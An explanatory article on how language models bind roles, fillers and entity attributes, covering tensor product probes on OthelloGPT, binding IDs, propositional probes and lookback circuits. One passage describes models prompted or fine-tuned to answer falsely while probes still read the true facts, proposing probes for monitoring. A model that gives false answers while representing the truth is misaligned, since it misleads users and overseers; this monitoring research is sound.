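The word "animal" has the matrix M₁M₂ in the first reading and M₂M₁ in the second. If both matrices are random and orthogonal, so are their products, and a word deep in the tree is encoded as strongly as one near the top. The error depends mainly on the number of words and is roughly √(L/n) for L words with one active feature each. The tensor product avoids this error but needs a vector whose dimension grows exponentially with depth.

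### What attention layers could implement

Matrix binding resembles what an attention head already does, because the head transforms the vectors it draws on with a fixed matrix. If one head at the verb attends to the agent and another to the patient, the verb's vector becomes

verb + A agent + B patient

for patients that come before the verb. In English the patient usually comes later, so in a language model that reads only earlier tokens, the sum would have to form at the patient or a later token.

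Wattenberg and Viégas list three ways transformers differ from the ideal version. They apply non-linear functions and rescale their vectors between steps. Training does not guarantee that different heads' matrices are far from each other or from the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Each head's matrix also has low rank, so it can transmit only part of the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a head passes on at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions. Such a head can still bind a feature if its matrix roughly preserves the length of that feature's vector.

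Attention could also build trees. A head in a later layer may copy a vector that already encodes an agent, and the copying multiplies that vector by a second matrix. Each additional level of nesting needs another layer, so this works only up to a fixed depth.

Forming tensor products of two changing vectors is harder. Smolensky's networks use special units that multiply the activation of a filler unit by that of a role unit, and Wattenberg and Viégas see no obvious counterpart to this tensor product code in deep learning architectures. Each neuron in the gated MLP layers of models such as Llama does multiply two values computed from the same vector, so these layers could compute individual products. But a transformer may not need to form the tensor product, because if a head always handles the same role, multiplying by that role's matrix gives the same vector as forming the tensor product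 and compressing it.

By the same argument, a head could implement circular convolution with a fixed role, but nothing in the architecture favours the pattern of repeated entries this requires. Binary codes seem least suited to transformers, which use continuous activations. They are somewhat more plausible given the finding that language models often represent the XOR of two features, but the usual binary codes use vectors with many ones rather than sparse features.

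### Linear in pairs but not in their parts

Matrix binding, the tensor product and circular convolution all satisfy Olah's two tenets if one treats each bound pair as a feature. The representation is the sum of one vector for "dog as agent" and another for "cat as patient". A stronger filler lengthens its pair's vector without changing the direction. A researcher can therefore find "dog as agent" with a linear probe without knowing the binding method.

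The same codes are not linear in the role and filler jointly. Doubling either vector doubles the product, but doubling both makes it four times as large. Adding before binding also creates pairs that nobody intended:

(dog + cat) ⊗ (agent + patient) = dog ⊗ agent + dog ⊗ patient + cat ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient

Mathematicians call such an operation bilinear. Adding a fixed agent vector to a dog vector therefore cannot produce "dog as agent". In Kanerva's code, the majority vote makes even the combination of bound pairs non-linear.

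A network could instead learn an unrelated direction for every filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely in language models because it requires so many separate concepts. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, the network would have to learn a million directions, whereas a tensor product code needs 50,020 vectors. If a network uses orthogonal matrices A and B for the agent and patient roles, the single matrix BAᵀ turns every filler's agent direction into its patient direction. If the directions are unrelated, a matrix fitted to some fillers will fail on the others. The decisive test is therefore whether a fitted matrix works on fillers left out of the fit.

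## Tests for role and filler structure in trained networks

Researchers have fitted tensor products to the activations of trained networks not designed to use them, to test whether the networks build pairs such as "dog as agent" by a general rule.

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues first studied recurrent networks that compress a sequence of up to six digits into one vector, which a second network, the decoder, turns back into the sequence. They approximated these vectors with tensor products by fitting a vector for each digit, a vector for each role, such as a position in the sequence, and a linear map. They then gave the decoder the approximations and measured how often it still produced the right sequence (substitution accuracy). For a network that reads from left to right, this was over 99% when the roles counted positions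 from both ends, 87% when they counted only from the left, and 0% when all digits shared one role, which is equivalent to a plain sum. But when the task was to sort the digits, which makes their original order irrelevant, the plain sum reached 89%. Plain sums also did nearly as well as structured roles on most tests of four networks that encode ordinary sentences. These networks seem to learn role structure only when their task requires it.

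### A factored probe for OthelloGPT

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for role and filler structure in OthelloGPT. The roles are the 64 squares of the board, and the fillers are the three states of a square ("mine", "yours" or empty). The linear probes that read the board with 99% accuracy use a separate direction for each combination of square and state, 192 in all. This method doesn't relate the direction that detects "D3 is mine" to the one that detects "E3 is mine".

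The factored probe learns a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each state (the study calls these colours), and a linear map M. The map turns the activation vector x into a small binding matrix B = M(x), and the score for square s being in state c is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

The probe multiplies B by a square vector and a state vector, which is the unbinding step of a tensor product code. With 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each state vector, it also reaches 99%. It has 56,582 parameters (64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512), compared with 98,304 (192 × 512) for the linear probes.

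Much of the saving comes from a redundancy in the linear probes rather than from the structure of the board. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction, so two directions per square are enough. Linear probes with two directions per square would have 65,536 parameters, and the saving would shrink from 42% to 14%.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary compression would do as well. When they kept only the 80 most important dimensions of the linear probes, which takes about as many parameters as the factored probe, accuracy fell to 85%. They needed 120 dimensions to get back to 99%. This comparison favours the factored probe, however, because training optimised it for accuracy, whereas the compression only discarded dimensions from existing probes.

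To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, the researchers edited its activations on 1,000 test positions. In each position, they changed the state of an occupied square so that different moves became legal. In the factored code, this means replacing r_s ⊗ f_old with r_s ⊗ f_new. They used an approximate inverse of M to convert the difference into a change to the activation vector, which they added at every layer. Then they compared the moves the model gave a probability above 1% with the legal moves on the edited board. The model made almost no errors, even after several edits at once.

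Adding the ordinary linear directions also brought the errors close to zero. The researchers tried a range of strengths for every edit on every test position, which helped both methods. The experiment is good evidence that OthelloGPT uses the information along these directions, but it cannot show that the model uses separate square and state vectors.

### Directions as projections

The factored probe contains a linear probe for every square and state. Each entry Bᵢⱼ of the binding matrix is the dot product of x with a fixed vector mᵢⱼ, so the score can be rewritten as

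score(s, c) = w · x, where w = Σ r_s[i] f_c[j] mᵢⱼ

and the sum runs over all entries of the matrix. Lee and colleagues compared these derived directions with the linear probes they had trained separately. The match was almost perfect for square vectors with 64 numbers and still close for 56. The first result was to be expected, because with 64 numbers every square can have a dimension to itself, and the factored probe is then just the linear probes written in another form. With fewer numbers, the squares have to share dimensions.

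This is what they mean when they suggest that linear directions may be projections of a more structured code. The direction for "D3 is mine" comes from combining a square vector for D3 with a state vector for "mine" and mapping the product into the activation space. A list of the 192 resulting directions does not show that 64 of them share a state vector, or that D3 and E3 are neighbours. Recovering the square and state vectors from the list requires a hypothesis about what they are, although computing the list from those vectors does not.

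The suggestion is interesting only if the factors are present in the network's activations and not just in the probe. One of the study's controls shows that high probe accuracy cannot establish this. The researchers replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial vectors. They assigned a random vector to each pair of square and state, then added up the 64 that described the board. The artificial vectors contained no shared square or state vectors, yet a factored probe trained on them also reached 99% accuracy.

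Better evidence comes from how the square vectors are arranged. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of OthelloGPT's square vectors belonged to squares that touch on the board, far more than in the controls. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in the cosine similarity of their vectors. It explained 24% for the random code, presumably because the states of nearby squares are correlated in real games, and only 3% for a control with randomly coloured boards. So OthelloGPT's activations seem to contain some information about the board's layout that did not come from the probe.

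Even this geometry is partly arbitrary, because stretching all the square vectors along some axis and adjusting M to compensate changes the cosine similarities but leaves every score the same. The comparison with the controls is still informative because all the probes had similar training. But Lee and colleagues avoid claiming that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate subspaces.

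### Fitting the whole activation vector

A probe extracts some information and ignores everything else in the vector. Zhang and McCoy set a harder task, which is to reproduce the entire vector from a list of fillers and roles. Their tensor product encoder computes

x̂ = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

and training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the map W and the constant b to minimise the squared difference from the real activation vector.

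They first fitted encoders to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The average substitution accuracy was 99.97%, and the average R² was 0.94. A fit can be good enough for the decoder without explaining everything in the vector. For one network that reverses sequences, the encoder explained only 83% of the variance, but the decoder made no mistakes with the fitted vectors.

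The second test used sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. For language models, Zhang and McCoy used the final layer's vector at the full stop, and R² was lower: 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest the language models did worse because training does not directly optimise this vector to represent the sentence.

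The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the unexplained 26 to 36% of the variance must come from particular combinations of these words, apart from any part due to flaws in the fit. A sum with one term for each word in its role cannot represent the effects of such combinations.

### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy then used the fitted encoders to derive four standard interpretability methods. The simplest is the additive analogy. If two sequences differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in second place, all the other terms cancel, and the difference between their vectors is

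W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

The difference is the same whatever the other numbers are. Starting with the vector for 2 1 7, subtracting the vector for 3 1 0 and adding the vector for 3 5 0 should therefore give approximately the vector for 2 5 7. With the recurrent networks' own vectors, such analogies on sequences of six numbers picked out the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Using differences computed from the fitted encoder worked at least as well, and the network then had to process only one sequence instead of three.

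To derive a linear probe, they approximately inverted W, unbound the role of interest and compared the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix. For Qwen3-8B, the derived probes identified the subject, verb and object with 98 to 100% accuracy, and probes trained in the usual way scored 99.9 to 100%. For the subject in the embedding model ModernBERT, the derived probe scored 90% and the trained probe 99%.

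The derived probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. In a GRU (a type of recurrent network) that reverses sequences, the trained probe for the first number was right only 59% of the time and the derived probe 57%. The decoder still recovered all six numbers from the same vector, so the linear probes missed information that the network could use.

The derived sparse autoencoder has one feature for each word-role pair, such as "linguist as subject". Zhang and McCoy scored each feature by how often it was more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it. The derived features averaged 99% over six models, compared with 89% for autoencoders trained without labels. But the derived version starts from the correct list of pairs, so it is fairer to compare it with autoencoders that also had the list during training, which scored 99% too.

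The derived autoencoders had an average R² of 0.96, slightly below the 0.98 of the trained ones. For the language models, the derived autoencoders' average R² was 0.98 or higher, although the tensor product encoders explained at most 74% of the variance. The autoencoders can explain more because they receive the activation vector itself and can adjust the strength of each feature, while the encoders receive only the three words.

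For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts in which the model has to complete a passive sentence with the subject of the active sentence before it. They compared activation vectors copied from a run with a different subject with vectors computed by adding the difference that the encoder predicts when one subject replaces another. In all three language models, the effects of the copied and computed patches had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and token positions.

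These results explain why the four methods work on the same activations. They are weaker evidence for a tensor product code than they appear, because the derivations work for any code that adds up one distinguishable vector for each pair of role and filler. A network with unrelated directions for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" would pass the same tests. The fitted encoders could also describe such a network exactly. Their filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and their role vectors have at least as many as there are roles, so W can map each pair to any vector. McCoy and colleagues point out this problem in their 2026 study and avoid it by leaving some pairs out of the fit.

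### Pairs left out of the fit

An encoder trained on "linguist" only as an object can predict the vector for "linguist" as a subject only if the network follows a general rule. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with artificial networks whose codes they knew. When the code gave each pair of word and role its own random vector, the encoder fitted the training pairs almost perfectly but failed completely on the withheld ones. With a true tensor product code, it succeeded on both.

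Zhang and McCoy ran a version of this test on their recurrent networks, withholding one number from each position. On sequences that contained a withheld pair, substitution accuracy averaged 94% (range 82–100%). For the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role, and R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This second result is weaker evidence because most of the test sentences had just one noun in an unfamiliar role, and the verb and the other noun also contribute to R².

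The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues extends the test to seven language models. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a list or sentence from the model's vector at the final full stop, then replaced that vector with one from a fitted encoder. For lists of five nouns in which every noun was new to its position, the decoder reproduced 86 to 90% of the lists in the three models with reported figures. An encoder without a general rule could only guess the order, and would be right once in 120 attempts.

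These figures come from the lists that the researchers used to tune a penalty on the filler and role vectors, so they may be slightly optimistic. Without the penalty, accuracy was zero because the encoder learned each pair separately. The penalty encourages the encoder to find shared structure, but it can't produce correct predictions about unfamiliar pairs if the language model has no such structure.

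They also tested sentences that describe two events with the same verb, like the dog chasing the cat and the bird chasing the worm. For all seven models, the fitted encoder placed withheld nouns far better than chance, except in some of the earliest layers. A single vector in an ordinary language model can therefore distinguish two such events systematically. Because the encoder had separate roles for the subjects of the first and second clauses, the result does not show whether the model builds both from a common subject role, as nested matrices would.

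McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses this structure by replacing GPT-OSS-20B's activations with fitted vectors at every layer, for all the parts of the input that varied. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal score.

They also edited the structure. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added those for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then usually answered as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

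Like the derived patches, these edits need only a sum of pair vectors, so the test on withheld pairs is again more informative. The fits to GPT-OSS passed that test clearly in five of the six tasks, but not in arithmetic. It is therefore unclear whether the model represents a number in a given place by a general rule or has learned each combination of number and place separately.

### Roles chosen in advance

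In all these studies, researchers chose the roles and fillers beforehand. They can reject a bad choice if it fits the data poorly. For example, in networks that manipulate sequences of letters, McCoy and colleagues found that 729 roles based on neighbouring letters fitted worse than 21 roles based on position, despite the extra parameters. But the method cannot reveal a role that nobody thought of, and a role can fit well even if its name is misleading. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the fit cannot distinguish the role "subject" from the role "second word".

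With more varied sentences, McCoy and colleagues found that roles based on word order fitted the full-stop vectors much better than roles based on grammar. But when GPT-OSS was making sentences passive or changing their tense, edits based on grammatical roles worked well, while edits based only on word order mostly failed. Some vectors may therefore encode who did what to whom mainly by word order, while others in the same model encode it by grammatical role.

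Othello is an especially favourable case. Every square is always in exactly one state, so different boards always have different sums over the 192 directions. Othello also has none of the bindings between separate events that cause trouble in language. The training data are artificial, since OthelloGPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, also decoded the model's board with tensor product probes, and found that the model gives illegal moves a total probability of at most about 7%. But they cite earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which may treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. The orderly code in the standard version may therefore depend on its unusually uniform training data.

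The factored probe reads the board no more accurately than the linear ones. The same may be true for roles in sentences. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe reads agent or patient almost perfectly from the residual stream of three language models, though not from the part that the J-lens picks out. Knowing the factors would be useful for predicting a direction without labelled examples of it, such as finding the direction for "D3 is yours" from what the probe has learned about D3 and about "yours" on other squares. Lee and colleagues did not withhold any pairs of square and state, so nobody yet knows whether OthelloGPT's directions are regular enough for this to work.

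## How language models track which attribute belongs to which entity

A transformer has a separate activation vector for each token, so it can store some relations as links between tokens rather than fitting them all into one vector. In the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the two people and two foods each have their own vector, so they are not mixed together in a sum. But the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last token, and producing "Ann" there requires some record that "pie" goes with "Ann" and not with "Pete".

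A language model has to record in its activations which attribute the prompt gives to which entity. It can store in its weights that Paris is the capital of France, because it learned this in training, but when a prompt introduces a person named Ann, the prompt is the model's only source of information about her.

### Binding ID vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, which they call a binding ID. They also proposed that the tag is a vector, and that the model simply adds it to the vector for the word. The running example then becomes

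Pete + b₁, jam + c₁, Ann + b₂, pie + c₂

Entities and attributes have different tag vectors, but the entity tag b₂ and the attribute tag c₂ stand for the same ID. To answer a question about one item, the model retrieves the other item with the same ID. Plain addition is enough, without matrix binding or products, because Pete + b₁ and Ann + b₂ stay in separate vectors.

Most of the experiments used prompts that place two people in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. In Meta's LLaMA-30B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one country's token with those from a prompt about other people and countries. The model then answered as if the person paired with the original country lived in the new one, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. They also changed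 the position encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is, so that the two names effectively swapped positions. This made almost no difference, so the model must match names and countries using something in their vectors rather than the tokens' positions.

To isolate the tags, the researchers subtracted the average vector of first countries from the average vector of second countries. The individual countries cancel out, which leaves c₂ − c₁. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should switch the two tags. When they did this, the share of questions answered according to the original prompt fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Switching the names' tags in the same way reduced it to at most 1%. Switching both returned it to at least 97%, because the two changes cancelled out, so the edits had not simply damaged the model. Random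 vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

They then tested tags that the model had not produced itself. They obtained two directions in the space of tags from prompts with three pairs, and assigned various combinations of these directions to the two pairs in a prompt. LLaMA-13B did little better than guessing when the two combinations were close together, but answered correctly when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients. Tags therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which many points can serve as tags, provided that different pairs get points far enough apart for the model to distinguish.

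A binding ID therefore does not name a concept. b₂ can mark Ann in one prompt and Bob in another, whereas the direction for "this is French" has the same meaning in every prompt. Switching both sets of tags showed that Ann and pie could even have the first pair's tags, provided that Pete and jam had the second pair's. In a list of features, the most informative label for b₂ would be "belongs to the second pair", which describes the layout of the prompt rather than anything about Ann.

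The tags also carry over between tasks. For prompts with three people and countries, the model was right 88% of the time with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Tags from short biographies gave 47%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, though they also found one question-answering task that the model solved differently.

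According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Dai and colleagues showed in 2024 that the order in which entities appear determines their tags. A low-dimensional part of an entity's vector encodes this order, and editing that part changes which attribute the model links to the entity. Later papers therefore often call the tags ordering IDs.

### Propositional probes

If bound tokens have matching tags, comparing the tags should show which tokens belong together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). Each of their texts gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, for a total of six propositions.

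The method first applies ordinary linear probes at every token to detect names, countries, occupations and foods. It then pairs each attribute with the name that has the most similar tag. The similarity of the tags at tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = xₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ xₜ

where the 50 columns of U span the binding subspace and the diagonal matrix S gives more weight to its more important directions. To find this subspace, the researchers computed a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how changes to a name's vector and an attribute's vector jointly affect the strength of the link between them. As a check, they exchanged only these 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions between two names. The model then exchanged the two people's attributes, even in prompts with three people, although the researchers had computed the subspace from prompts with two. Random subspaces did not have this effect.

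Feng and colleagues scored the results by dividing the number of propositions the probes got right by the number in either the probes' list or the correct one. The average score was 0.99 on texts built from the simple templates used for training, 0.90 when GPT-3.5 had rewritten them as short stories, and 0.78 when it had translated the stories into Spanish. Asking the model directly gave 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78. The probes got all six propositions right for 55% of the English stories, compared with 93% for direct questions.

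The probes are more useful when the model's answers are unreliable. Putting "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts reduced the score for direct questions to 0.49, while the probes stayed at 0.99. After the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, direct questions scored zero and the probes scored 0.68. These results suggest that a model can accurately represent who has which attribute while giving false answers about it, which would make such probes useful for monitoring.

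The method is still far from being able to read propositions in general. It infers the relation from the type of attribute rather than reading it directly, so a country always means "lives in". In the running example, it could link Ann to pie but not determine whether she loves or hates it. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third, even though the exchange experiment had worked for them.

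### The lookback circuit

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses ordering IDs to reach an answer. The paper mainly studies Llama-3-70B on short stories about two characters in a restaurant. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes is in her container.

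The circuit works much like pointers in a computer program. The model copies an ID to two places. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information it may need later. It stores the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. There, an attention head turns the pointer into a query and takes its dot product with a key computed from each earlier token. The dot product is high where the address matches the pointer, so the head copies the payload from that token.

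This happens twice in the restaurant stories. The first lookback uses the IDs of the character and the container to find the drink's ID, and the second uses that ID to find the drink itself. Before the second lookback, the vector at the last token contains something like "the second drink" rather than "coffee".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from a second story into the first. In the second story, Carla comes before Bob and fills her container with tea, and the question is the same. When they copied the vector from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the drink itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have pointed to the first drink, which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. If the pointer had been the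 name "Carla", the model would still have answered "coffee".

The evidence covers 80 stories with a fixed structure, all of which the model had answered correctly. Another lookback appears when the text states that one character can see what the other is doing. It seems to retrieve information about the observed character, but the researchers could not determine exactly what information because the stories had only two characters.

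### Position, words and direct pointers

By 2025, the usual account was that models retrieve bound items by their position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that this holds only for short lists, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms. For the question "Who loves pie?", the three would work as follows:

- The positional mechanism determines that "pie" is in the second group and retrieves the person in the second group.
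- The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" and retrieves the person from the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "Ann" itself to find the token "Ann".

The last of these is useful, even though the model appears to need the answer in order to look it up. A token's vector can draw only on the text before it, so the vector at "Ann" cannot record what she loves, and a search for "pie" will not find that vector. But the vector at "pie" can store a pointer to "Ann", which the last token can retrieve and follow. The question "What does Ann love?" doesn't have this problem, because "pie" comes after "Ann" and its vector can include her name.

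#### Separating the mechanisms

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts in which they lead to different ones. One prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model does next depends on what this vector contains:

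| Content of the copied vector | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|
| "The second group" | Jam |
| "The group with Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tea |

This test covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two models did ten tasks each, and the other seven did two each.

With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when the copied vector pointed to the start or end of the list. When the vector pointed to the middle, the mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. The lexical mechanism accounted for much of the rest when the requested item came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first, as expected from the reading order. For items in between, models used both.

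The 20% figure understates the influence of position because it includes only answers from exactly the indicated group. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the indicated one. The positional signal is therefore still present in the middle of a list, but imprecise.

A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would have the same effect in this test, so the researchers tested the reflexive mechanism separately. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the first. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer made the model give the second prompt's answer, but copying it one layer later made the model answer "cod". The earlier vector must have contained a pointer, which has no target if the prompt does not contain "cod".

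#### The combined model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote down a formula for how the mechanisms combine. If they point to groups p, l and r, the score of the item in group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex[l] · [i = l] + w_ref[r] · [i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if its equation is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single group. For 20 groups, the formula has only 44 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted them to results from Gemma 2 2B for 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and used the rest for tuning and testing.

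They compared the predicted probabilities of the 20 possible answers with the real ones, using a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1:

| Version of the formula | First item in group | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
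| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper describes the first row as 95% agreement, which does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers, since even equal probabilities score about 0.5. The gap between the full formula (0.95) and the previous account, exact position (0.44), is more striking, but letting the positional signal blur closes more than half of it. Removing position altogether lowers the average score more than removing either of the other mechanisms. Models still rely heavily on position in long lists, but the positional signal is too imprecise to be the whole explanation.

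The mechanisms also interact in ways that the formula leaves out. The lexical signal gets stronger when the group it points to is near the one indicated by position, and weaker when that group is near the one indicated by the reflexive pointer. The formula fits well without these effects, so they probably matter little on average.

#### What this changes about the earlier results

Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues, used prompts with only two or three groups, so every group was near the start or the end, where the positional signal is sharp. They also asked only about the last item in a group, so they had no occasion to discover the reflexive mechanism. Their experiments remain good evidence about short lists, and in the restaurant stories position clearly overrode the character's name. But they don't establish that the same circuit explains retrieval from a long document.

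To better approximate long documents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added up to 500 tokens of irrelevant sentences between groups. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more blurred. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. This may help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts.

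*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) adds evidence that order matters and gives a geometric reason for the blurring. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changes when the question is about Bob instead of Alice. The average change over many lists is a steering vector from the first fact to the second. When Zhou added such vectors in new lists of four facts about other people and foods, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the food from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Adding random vectors almost never produced the intended answer.

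The vectors encode the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact, and questions about her produced vectors closer to those for second facts at least 96% of the time. In lists of up to eight facts, the points for later facts were increasingly close together, and steering worked less well for facts whose points were close to others. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse tags that are close together.

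Zhou's results do not rule out the other two mechanisms. Order of mention explained only 29% of the variation between questions in Gemma, the lists were much shorter than 20 groups, and most questions asked for the last item. Zhou accepts that models also use lexical and reflexive retrieval for long lists.

### What a list of features at each token would show

Suppose a researcher had a complete and accurate list of the features active at each token of "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The features at "Ann" and "pie" would both include the tag "second pair". If the foods changed places, that tag would be active at "jam" instead of "pie". The researcher could work out who loves what from the list, but only by keeping track of which features occur at the same token and knowing that a shared tag means a link. A list that left out the tokens would be the same for both sentences: two people, two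 foods, and two tags of each kind. Reversing the order of the two statements would change every tag without changing the facts.

The list would have no entry for "Ann loves pie", because the link is a match between two vectors. Finding it requires comparing tokens, as propositional probes do. Feng and colleagues measured how much the probes depend on this comparison by replacing the binding subspace with a random one while leaving the probes for names and attributes unchanged. The score on the template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Assigning three of the six attributes to the wrong person gives the same score, because the predicted and correct lists then share three of their nine distinct propositions.

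Pointers are also hard to label because their effect depends on the prompt. The vector that pointed to "cod" did not make the model say "cod" in a prompt without that word, and Zhou's vector for the second fact leads to a different food in every list. A method that labels directions by the words they make more likely, such as the J-lens, might therefore find no consistent meaning for them.

Even if a feature is correctly labelled, the model may not use it for retrieval. A preliminary study in jackransome's *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds* trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to read a character's ordering ID from the name, which they did with 98% accuracy. Swapping the probes' three main dimensions between two names never changed the model's answer, whereas swapping three dimensions chosen for their effect on the output changed it 86% of the time.

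Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar gap in Qwen3-32B. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a linear probe can read Alice's trait at Bob's tokens as well as at her own, along a largely separate set of directions. To test whether the model uses both copies, they replaced activations with those from a list with the traits swapped. When the model had to name the tall character, replacing activations at the described characters' own tokens changed the answer, but doing so at the following characters' tokens had no effect. However, the information about Alice at Bob's tokens did influence the answer to "Who came after Alice?"

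This reliance on separate tokens can cause errors when a sentence forces two links onto one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" completes both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes". Open models scored near chance on questions about such sentences, but they did not have this difficulty when each statement had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer the questions, but nobody outside Anthropic and Google can inspect the models' activations to find out how.

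## Reading a relation from two vectors

Binding IDs link items within a prompt, but a model learns many other relations in training. To complete "The capital of France is", a language model has to get from a vector for France to a vector for Paris, and it has to do something different for "The currency of France is". Researchers have looked for a simple calculation on a subject vector s and an object vector o that shows whether a given relation holds between them.

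A linear probe that receives both vectors is too weak for this, just as it was for comparing two colours. Its score, w · s + u · o, ranks the objects in the same order for every subject, so if it puts Paris above Rome as the capital of France, it does the same for Italy. Four other forms are common:

| Form | Formula | What it can express | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | o ≈ s + v | One-to-one relations whose pairs all differ in the same way | Cannot turn different subjects into the same object |
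| Linear map | o ≈ As + b | Also many-to-one and symmetric relations | Predicts a single object vector for each subject |
| Bilinear score | sᵀMo | Also relations with several correct objects | Needs a candidate object to score |
| Distance after projection | Squared length of Bs − Bo | Closeness, including distance in a tree | Has the same value in both directions |

These forms are closely related. An offset is a linear map in which A is the identity matrix. If we score candidate objects by their dot product with a map's output, the score contains (As) · o, which is a bilinear score with M = Aᵀ. The squared distance expands to |Bs|² + |Bo|² − 2sᵀBᵀBo, so it also contains a bilinear score.

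### Offsets

In 2013, researchers noticed that the word vectors of a recurrent language model roughly satisfy

king − queen ≈ man − woman

The same vector v leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". Lee and colleagues think this discovery probably helped make linear representations a prominent idea.

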